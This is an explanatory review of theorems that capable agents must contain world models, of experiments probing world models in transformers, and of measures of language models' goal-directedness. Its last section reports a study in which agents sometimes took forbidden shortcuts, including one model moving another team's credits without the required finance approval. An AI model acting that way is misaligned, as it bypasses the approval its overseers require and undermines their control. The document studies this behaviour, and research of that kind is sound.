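The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and always does the same thing in the same situation. A typical language-model agent does neither, since it sees only the output of its commands and samples its replies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The extended theorem also requires competence at fewer goals. An agent therefore cannot avoid learning about its environment by acting at random.

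*What Capable Agents Must Know* drops the worst-case requirement as well. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average over a stated set of tasks, each of which reduces to a bet between two options. Regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. If an event has a probability of 0.8, an agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time. One that bets against it 10% of the time wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, for a regret of 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075. An observer who knows the regret can reverse this calculation to find how often the agent bets wrongly. Betting wrongly on a near coin flip adds little regret, so low regret shows only that the agent is usually right about clear cases.

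When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi uses almost the same either-or goals as Richens and colleagues. With N attempts per goal and an average regret of r, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√N + r/c + smaller terms

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and γ can be any number between 0 and 1/2. Since c is always below 1, the limit never falls below r, however many attempts the goals involve. With an average regret of 0.05, the guaranteed error stays above 0.05. The worst-case theorem has no such floor, so the weaker premise comes at a price.

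If part of the state is hidden, the observer asks about tests instead of transitions. A test is a series of actions together with an event that might follow, for example running a build and seeing no errors. Low regret forces the agent to bet correctly on most clear-cut tests, but simple bets for or against an event cannot distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent should switch to the lottery when its chance exceeds the probability of the event. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error is at most

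2r + 1/(4K²)

Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01 give 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

The paper also has a theorem about memory. Two situations can look the same on screen even though in one of them the agent broke a configuration file an hour ago. A build will succeed with probability 0.8 if the file is intact and 0.2 if it is broken. An agent that does not remember which situation it is in must make the same bet on the build in both, and its regret averages 0.375 across the two whichever way it bets. Low regret on such pairs therefore proves that the agent's memory distinguishes them. This theorem does describe something inside the agent, though not the form the memory takes. Nayebi reports no experiments.

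### How much one optimal policy reveals

The results so far require competence at many tasks. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer can learn from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. At the start, the observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The agent sees the full state, has no memory, and always takes the same action in the same state. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. Learning the optimal policy then gives the observer exactly

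(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment.

The proof groups the possible environments by which policy is optimal. The groups hardly overlap, because two policies almost never tie. They are also the same size, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, which pairs up the members of any two groups. With m actions and n states there are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original range, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward or average reward, with a minor exception for some one-step tasks.

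An environment with 20 states and five actions, the size used in the 2025 simulation, has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities. One optimal policy provides only about 46 bits of information about all of them together. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task while we can learn almost nothing from its policy about how the rest of its environment works, which fits the view that general competence requires a detailed model.

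The formula also covers most one-step tasks. This is consistent with the finding that one-step agents reveal no limits on any probability, because an observer can learn something about a probability without being able to limit its range. Suppose the success rates of two commands could each be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the first works more often than the second raises the first command's expected success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, but that rate could still be any value above 0.

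The result does not yet apply to realistic agents, whose policies may be random, have memory or be slightly worse than optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave these cases to future work. The calculation also requires the observer to know that the policy is optimal, because otherwise the observer can learn nothing about the environment from the policy.

### Which premises could someone check?

The table compares what each result requires and what it yields. The last column is a judgement about language-model agents, since none of the papers tests one.

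| Result | What the agent must do | What an observer can recover | Could someone check this for a language-model agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Choose well after every mixture of local interventions, in an unmediated task | An approximate causal graph and its probabilities | Only for a few variables |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Adapt to every such shift, in a mediated task | The causal model (in the workshop version, without the decision's direct effects) | Only for a few variables, where the experimenter can impose the shifts |
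| Richens and colleagues | Achieve many multi-step goals with a limited failure rate, seeing the full state | Approximate transition probabilities | Partly: an experimenter can try a sample of goals, but cannot confirm a worst-case limit |
| Nayebi | Do well on average over a stated set of bets | Approximate transition probabilities, or predictions for the tests used | Yes, for tests that the experimenter can repeat |
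| Harwood and colleagues | Follow the optimal policy for one reward function | A fixed number of bits | Only where someone can compute the optimal policy |

Nayebi's premise is the most practical because it needs no causal graph and an experimenter can measure an average over a sample of tests. He suggests that bets against lotteries could work for frontier agents in open-ended settings. An experimenter could put a coding agent in a software environment that resets to a saved state. Before a build, the agent would choose, for each of ten lotteries, whether to enter the lottery or bet on the build's success. The experimenter would then run the build many times from the saved state to find its true success rate.

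But in this set-up the bet has no effect on the environment, so an agent could bet accurately on the build and then ignore that knowledge when it decides what to do. The goal-based procedure of Richens and colleagues has a similar gap, because it assumes the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. As they point out, the procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal, whereas planning uses the model and goal to derive the policy. A mistake about the goal can then produce a wrong model, as with the 2024 method.

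Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents with mistaken beliefs. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is inaccurate. This variant would be more useful for the definitions of intention and deception, which depend on what the agent believes. It still requires knowing the agent's goal, and it assumes that the agent has a world model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

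## 2022 to 2026: looking for causal world models in trained language models

The theorems of 2024 and 2025 show what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough. Researchers have tested whether trained networks have learned it in three ways. Some read a representation of the world from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and then change that representation. Some check whether a network's outputs fit a single underlying world, and others ask a language model causal questions in words. The evidence comes partly from small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on games, routes or orbits, and partly from language models themselves.

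The results are hard to compare because "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for predictive models, video generators and simulators, and that even a policy can be said to contain a world model implicitly. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, distinguish three things called world models: predictors, which give what is likely to happen next; representations, which turn raw observations into usable variables; and causal models, which specify mechanisms and so can be used to work out the effects of interventions. A network can have a good predictor without having a causal model.

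Training on text could produce any of them. Zhu points out that predicting the next token is a different task in different contexts. In a log of commands and their results, predicting the next command means learning a policy, and predicting the result means learning what the command does. But a log records only what people chose to do. If engineers restart a server only after fixing the fault, a model trained on their logs will wrongly predict that restarts work in general. Kori and Russo rule this out by requiring that, given the known state, no unmeasured variable influences both the action and its outcome.

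### Reading a board from activations

In the best-known experiment of the first type, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. The network saw only lists of moves, never a board. The researchers looked for a representation of the board using probes, simple functions that predict a fact from a network's activations, such as whether a square is empty. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, are enough to read the board.

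An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Levine explains that finding out requires an intervention, such as overwriting part of the activations with their values on a different input and checking whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues intervened by changing the board that the activations represented. The network's predictions changed to suit the new board, even for positions outside the range of its training data. Richens and Everitt cite this case and conclude that the network had learned and was using something "much like a causal model".

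The experiment addresses a question their theorems leave open, because it finds a representation inside the network and not just information in its policy. It is weaker evidence about causal knowledge, because the list of moves completely determines an Othello board. There are no hidden causes to infer, and the network never has to separate causation from correlation, as the medical assistant must with painkillers.

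Similar methods work on language models, at least for some features. Levine reports that Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of several publicly released chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. They could turn refusal on or off by adding or subtracting this direction. But the direction concerns the model's own behaviour, not the state of its environment. Levine also calls this kind of steering brittle and unreliable in many cases.

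### Checking outputs against one world

A network can predict almost every next step correctly without having a coherent picture of the world. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) restates a strict criterion that Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed in 2024. The world has a finite number of states, and a rule δ(q, a) gives the state that follows when someone takes action a in state q, or "reject" if the action is impossible. A model m recovers this world if, for every valid state q, every sequence s that leads to q and every action a,

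m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) ≠ reject

The model must therefore give some probability to every possible action and none to any impossible one, so two sequences that end in the same state must allow exactly the same next actions.

In an invented example, a corridor has 100 rooms and the only actions are "left" and "right". A model that does not track its location and always allows both actions is right in the 98 rooms between the ends. Its average score over all rooms would be nearly perfect, but it fails the criterion because it allows a move through the wall at either end.

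Vafa and colleagues found failures of this type in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed turns that were possible. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these proposals contained streets that do not exist, and the networks performed poorly when forced to take detours.

Their 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns most readily from a small amount of new data. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted them well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. It had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning the law that explains them.

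A network that passes the 2024 criterion might still lack a causal model, because the criterion covers only which actions are possible, not what makes one result more likely than another. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* makes this point about recordings of several agents, whose hidden intentions can distort what a network learns about the effects of their actions. It proposes conditioning on enough of the history to d-separate each action from those intentions.

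### Why incoherent models do not refute the theorems

The taxi networks' results are consistent with the theorems. The networks performed well without an accurate map, but only on familiar routes. The 2024 theorem requires low regret after every mixture of local interventions, and a network that fails after a detour does not meet that requirement. The theorem would lead us to expect this kind of failure, because it implies that an agent whose policy does not yield an accurate model must do badly after some change.

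An experiment could show that the theorem's assumptions describe real systems poorly, though it couldn't refute the proof. For example, a network might do well after every change researchers could think of, but the causal model recovered from its choices might be badly wrong. The researchers would then suspect that they had used the wrong utility function, left out a variable, or missed the changes that matter.

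For the same reason, a high average score on a benchmark does not establish that a language model has causal knowledge. Levine adds that several algorithms may fit the training data equally well, so two networks with the same training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each one learned.

### The "causal parrots" dispute

The easiest way to look for a causal world model is to ask a language model causal questions, but the results are the hardest to interpret. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did better than earlier methods on several causal reasoning benchmarks. That year Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that such models may be "causal parrots". Training text contains many statements such as "smoking causes cancer", so a model can give the right answer by repeating them. Richens and Everitt cite both papers and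 describe the matter as debated.

Some later researchers are sceptical. *Causal Cartographer*, which presents a system for answering counterfactual questions, claims that language models have not demonstrated causal reasoning beyond memorised relationships. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) makes the narrower claim that the common-sense causal knowledge that language models pick up from text is often incomplete, incorrect or inapplicable to the environment at hand.

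The narrower claim seems easier to defend. Knowledge can be causal regardless of its source, and people also learn most of what they know about medicine or machines from being told. Text has an advantage over purely observational data because it includes reports of experiments. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data does not identify, and these reports can help identify one.

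The dispute is therefore about whether a model can apply what it has read to a new situation. An experimenter could test this with relationships that appear in no text, for example by giving a model logs from two devices with invented names. The logs would show that the devices usually switch on and off together, and would include a few trials in which someone switched one off by hand, revealing which device controls the other. The model would then have to choose which switch to use to shut down the second device. A model that only repeats causal statements would have read none about these devices. Scoring its choice of switch as well as its explanation would bring the test closer to the theorems, which concern decisions rather than verbal answers.

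### Language models as partial world models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Jonathan Richens (2026), is the paper that most directly links the theorems to language models. In this paper, an affordance is an action that would achieve its intended result in the current state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. A partial world model predicts the results of only these actions.

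The paper's main theorem adapts the 2025 result on agents that achieve many goals. It relaxes the premise by letting the agent do badly on some tasks. Let regret be the gap between the agent's probability of success at a task and the best achievable one. For tasks of up to n steps, the chance that the agent's regret exceeds ζ on a randomly drawn task must be at most δ. The policy of such an agent then determines an estimate P′ of the transition probabilities P for the afforded actions, with

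P(|P′ − P| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))), ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)), and ε is any number above zero. For example, suppose that n is 100 and the agent's regret exceeds 0.1 on at most 5% of tasks. Then φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above roughly 0.105 is less than 3%.

This premise is closer to how developers evaluate language models, which do well on most tasks and fail at some. But the theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic and that its failures on different tasks are independent. A language model that misreads one kind of instruction will probably fail at every task that uses that kind of instruction, so testing it on many such tasks would not average out the error.

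#### An experiment with blocks

The experiments instead used a pretrained language model to predict what each action would do. In a simulated robotics task, a search program used these predictions to plan how to move blocks on a table close to each other. The program could consider any action with the full world model, but only those the language model had first listed as possible with the partial one. In a third version, an ordinary program supplied the correct list of possible actions. The search could run four simulations of up to ten steps each. The table gives the averages for three blocks.

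| Version | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full world model | 0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Partial, list from the language model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial, correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

Narrowing the choice of actions helps because it reduces the number of possible plans, from 3.2 million five-step plans with 20 actions to 1,024 with four. However, the version that relied on the language model for its list did not save any calls, because producing the list also takes calls.

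The partial model still did better on harder tasks. When Khetarpal and colleagues tested the resulting policies in the simulator, the average reward rose from 0.79 to 1.56 with five blocks and from −0.84 to 0.21 with seven. These averages come from only four runs, and the 0.21 has a standard deviation of 0.62.

The experiment shows that a language model's predictions can be useful for planning if the planner queries the model selectively. It does not test the theorem, because the researchers asked the language model directly what would happen next, whereas the theorem is about inferring a model from an agent's choices. Another of their experiments shows the limits of having a good world model. They gave the search program a perfect simulator but a faulty list of possible actions, and it failed badly with a limited search budget.

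### Adding the missing knowledge

If a language model's causal knowledge does not fit its environment, developers can supply a better causal model. Gkountouras and colleagues train a separate causal world model on the environment using causal representation learning, a family of methods for finding the causal variables behind raw observations such as images. The language model can then plan with the learned model's predictions instead of its own.

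This combination outperformed language models that reasoned alone, most clearly on longer plans. The gain suggests that the language models lacked some knowledge of the environments or could not use it reliably over many steps. Gkountouras and colleagues note that the environments were relatively simple and that the method needs labelled causal variables, which someone still has to specify.

An agent might also plan better because it has extra information about the environment, whether or not that information is causal. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) can separate these explanations because it compares agents given a causal structure discovered by experiment with agents given the true structure, a graph of observed transitions without causal meaning, predictions based on past trajectories, or no world model. It sensibly does not treat the true structure as an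 upper limit on success, since an agent can have the right graph and use it badly.

Another option is to train the language model to predict the consequences of its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent's actions but does not directly teach it what effects those actions have. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added a second training signal by having the model predict the environment's response to each action. The table gives success rates for two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, trained with a common algorithm called GRPO, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

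| Model size and task | Reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, ALFWorld | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights, WebShop | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| 7 billion weights, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| 7 billion weights, WebShop | 66.5% | 70.5% |

With a stronger training algorithm, the larger model improved by only one percentage point on ALFWorld, from 90.8% to 91.8%. These results may mean that the more successful agents had already learned much of what they could learn from the extra signal, as the 2025 theorem would suggest. But Lu and colleagues did not set out to test that theorem, and an agent whose success rate is already close to 100% has less room to improve. Higher success rates also do not show that the added knowledge is causal in the stronger sense of the 2024 theorem.

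### Extracting causal graphs for safety analysis

None of these experiments applies the theorems' extraction procedures to a language model, and a brief search of preprints found no other work that does. Extraction from sampled answers remains an open problem. Levine suggests starting with two-variable diagrams, where one can compute exactly which causal models fit the observed behaviour, and measuring how much worse the method performs when it has to estimate the agent's choices from samples.

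It takes about 400 answers to tell a model that picks an option 55% of the time from one that picks it half the time. The earlier example of sorting bug reports is larger, with ten binary variables, and the observer has to find 512 points where the answer changes. If finding each point takes five rounds of 400 questions, the observer needs roughly a million answers for a single direct cause of the utility. Collecting that many answers from a language model is expensive but possible. It is harder to establish that the model's regret is low enough for the result to be meaningful.

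Richens and Everitt propose using extracted models to support causal definitions of harm, deception and incentives, but how well this would work depends on the definition. Deception and intention depend on what the agent itself believes. An agent that meets the theorem's premise has nearly correct beliefs about the relevant variables, so a model of the environment is also a model of its beliefs. If an agent has false beliefs, a model of the environment doesn't capture them, and an observer needs to know them to tell whether the agent deceived someone or was simply mistaken. Harm depends on the actual environment, but causal definitions of harm usually compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the extracted model may not be enough to answer that counterfactual question.

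The interventions needed to study incentives are hard to carry out. To find out whether a recommender relies on changing its users' opinions, an observer has to know how its choices would differ if those opinions were held fixed. Nobody can hold real people's opinions fixed. A developer can do so with simulated users, but must first write a program that determines how posts affect their opinions, and that program already contains the causal graph. Extracting a causal graph is therefore more useful for machines and other systems that people can intervene on but do not yet understand.

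The choice of variables also matters. Kori and Russo argue that researchers should ask which parts of a world model the data can identify for a particular purpose. Two models of a table might store the red and blue blocks in opposite places and still lead to the same decisions. But merging a user's opinions and clicks into one variable would make a model less useful for incentive analysis, because it would hide the path that researchers are trying to find. Levine mentions work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models with the same predictions must translate into one another. If a language model met such conditions, researchers would have more reason to expect its variables to match theirs.

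For now, it is more practical to get the graph from the environment, as Gkountouras and colleagues do, and then test the agent on the few links that matter. A developer worried about manipulation could apply the behavioural test for intention to a chat assistant by telling it in some trials that the user's opinion is already settled. This would test the path through the user's opinion that incentive analysis identifies as a risk, though it would not recover a complete world model.

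## 2024 to 2026: measuring whether language models pursue goals and respond to incentives

An incentive affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent pursues the goal that the incentive serves. The causal definition of agency from 2022 gives a yes-or-no test for whether a system adapts its policy to the effects of its actions. Since 2024, researchers have also tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, at first mostly in small simulated environments and then in language models. Some define goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and others as how much of its ability a system uses to pursue a goal. The same system can score high on one measure and low on the other.

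### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They first need a prediction of how an agent with a given utility function would act, without assuming that the agent is perfect. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. In a one-step task, this policy chooses decision d with probability

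π_β(d) = exp(β × E[U | d]) / (sum of exp(β × E[U | d′]) over all options d′)

where each expectation also takes account of what the agent has observed. The number β sets how strongly the choice depends on utility. If β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. MEG is the accuracy of the best such prediction, compared with a random guess among the m options:

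MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(D) − log(1/m)]

D is the decision the system actually makes. For longer tasks, the calculation includes later rewards and sums the result over all decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, which requires β = log 2, so

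MEG = 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that moves towards it 80% of the time, because MEG reflects how unlikely a result is to be an accident, whether it is good or bad.

If the decision cannot affect the utility, MEG is zero and the agent has no instrumental control incentive. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if some intermediate variables d-separate an agent's decisions from its target, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, an agent that aims at a result next week, and can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, also appears to aim at something tomorrow. Behaviour alone is therefore not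 always enough to tell whether an agent pursues something as a means or as an end.

The paper's experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent walks to a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. When the researchers made an optimal policy act at random more often, its MEG fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. This lowered MEG with respect to the true reward, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. When they instead used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, MEG stayed high. The policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted it better.

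MEG can fail to separate motivation from ability. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell and always heads for where the cheese seems to be, which is right 80% of the time. Another always knows where the cheese is but goes the wrong way 20% of the time. If the diagram shows both mice observing the cheese's location, both score 0.19. If it showed what the first mouse smells, that mouse would score the maximum of 0.69, but drawing that diagram requires knowing the limits of the mouse's senses. The limits of a language model's arithmetic or planning are harder to represent in a diagram.

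MacDermott and colleagues did not test language models. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative because, for any deterministic policy, some utility function over texts fits it perfectly. An experimenter would have to choose a target outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, and could miss a goal the model pursues by choosing poorly. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment and may be intractable for large problems.

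Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that is easier to compute. They compare two ways in which a policy could arise, as a near-optimal policy for a randomly chosen reward function or as a random choice among all policies:

G(π) = P(π | near-optimal for a random reward) / P(π | random policy)

If the two origins are equally common and a classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives G = 4. Xu and Rivera trained such classifiers on policies from 10,000 small random environments. Policies rated as more goal-directed tended to reach more states and stay in place less often.

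Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 on maths problems, scoring either every token or one random token per text. A classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a different set of problems. They treat the single-token score as analogous to a reward that only a few states provide, which an agent would have to plan far ahead to reach. The analogy is loose, and recognising how a model was trained does not show that it has a goal.

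### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with performance. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has, and they count only unused ability as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

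GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

R is the model's score on the task, R_random is the score from acting at random, and R_full is the score the model would get by making full use of its relevant abilities.

As an invented example, suppose that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks. Random choices give towers of 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 16.2 cm, and its actual towers average 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is

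(15.9 − 15.0) / (16.2 − 15.0) = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75

A weaker model that could manage only 15.9 cm would score 1 with the same towers. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its ability.

#### Four tasks with blocks

The experiments took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The models acted by writing commands and could reason in words before each one. In some tasks they had to measure the blocks, and each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. One reading of an 8 cm block is therefore typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of nine readings by less than 0.3 cm. The models could take any number of readings.

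| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height | No model clearly reached full goal-directedness |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements | Several models reached full goal-directedness |
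| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | The same, and building a specified arrangement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build two equal towers | All of the above | No model clearly reached full goal-directedness |

To estimate a model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests. Suppose that three blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.8 cm high. The simulation adds errors of the size the model made when it only had to estimate a height, for example −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 cm. The estimates are then 8.7, 7.8 and 7.9 cm, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks and gets 16.8 cm instead of the best possible 17.0. The average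 over 10,000 simulations is the estimate of how the model would score if it fully used its ability.

The researchers queried eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall in the two measuring tasks was so small that it may not be real. Models usually fell short because they took too few readings. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings,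 and continued without taking any.

Taking fewer readings does not always lead to a worse tower. In another published run, the same model measured two short blocks once each and two tall ones four times each, then built the tallest possible tower. The formula does not penalise this, because it depends on the height of the tower and not the number of readings. On average, though, most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed.

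The scores differed from task performance. On Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general property of a model and not just its response to one task.

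Long inputs can also make language models less accurate. To check this explanation, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of the measuring tasks one at a time in one long conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so input length does not fully explain the shortfall.

The researchers also added motivational prompts and reported the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers fell well short of what the model's measured ability predicted.

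#### What the score leaves out

The estimate of ability is accurate only if a model tries its best on the separate parts. If it also takes too few readings when estimating a single height, the method underestimates its ability and so overestimates its goal-directedness. In the invented example, lowering the estimate for full use of ability from 16.2 cm to 16.0 cm would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.9. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, which their results support but do not prove. They also assume that the models understand how the parts fit together, and in three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

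The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still have other goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and these aims compete with careful measurement.

All the tasks involve blocks, and Everitt and colleagues want hundreds of tasks in many domains. They excluded runs that a model did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, mostly runs by smaller models. They also tried reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's replies. Their absence is a serious gap, since by late 2026 the eight models tested were far behind the leading ones. A brief search found no repeat of the block tasks on newer models.

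### A reasoning model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

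The most relevant test for incentive theory placed a key on the grid. The model collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and still collected it in 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door. The theory predicts this large drop for an agent that pursues the goal, because removing the door cuts the only causal path from the key to the goal and so removes any instrumental control incentive on the key.

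The remaining 17% needs another explanation. Some of these runs may have passed over the key by chance, but 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs, although the key was useless. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, an association that a diagram of the task would not show.

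The researchers also tried to determine whether the model's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs or a lack of goal-directedness. They trained a probe to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations, then checked its moves against that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map. But the decoded map predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real map did, and with only four directions, a move can match a wrong map by chance. Overwriting activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it at every layer at once, so they have not established that the model uses the map they decoded.

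### Does usefulness change behaviour?

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested more recent models on seven office-like tasks in a computer terminal. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a team's cloud services running while the team's budget is nearly spent. It can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team, which normally requires approval from the finance department. The prompt does not mention the shortcut, so the agent has to find it in the files and tools.

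The researchers ran each of ten models three times on each of the eight variants of every task, for 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. A program checked each environment's final state to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Some counts in the table come from the differences between variants that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Variant | Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help? | Other conditions | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
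|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | official route open | 4 |
| B | no | yes | as A, with monitoring | 6 |
| C | unclear | yes | as A, with vague rules | 14 |
| D | no | yes | as A, but success is critical | 4 |
| E | no | yes | as D, with existential stakes | 3 |
| F | yes | yes | official route open | 17 |
| G | yes | no | official route open | 1 |
| H | no | yes | official route blocked | 37 |

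Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. F and G both allow the shortcut, so comparing them isolates the effect of its usefulness. Agents took it in 8.1% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it did not. Blocking the official route, which made the forbidden shortcut necessary for success, raised the rate from 1.9% in A to 17.6% in H. Raising the stakes had almost no effect on the rate.

This pattern fits the theory of instrumental control incentives. Suppose utility depends only on completing the budget task, and let X be whether the other team's credits move. In G, moving them does not help, so there is no incentive on X. In H, every successful policy moves them, so holding X at "not moved" would turn success into failure, and there is an incentive. In A and F, the official route also works. If that route is just as good, some optimal policy succeeds without the transfer, so strictly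 there is no incentive. If the shortcut saves effort that the agent cares about, there is a weak incentive. The counts rise in the same order, from G to F where the shortcut is allowed and from A to H where it is not.

Even in H, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. A utility function that counted only task success would not predict this, but one that also gave enough weight to following the rules would. In one run of the budget task, scaling down services still left a shortfall of 500 credits. GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later.

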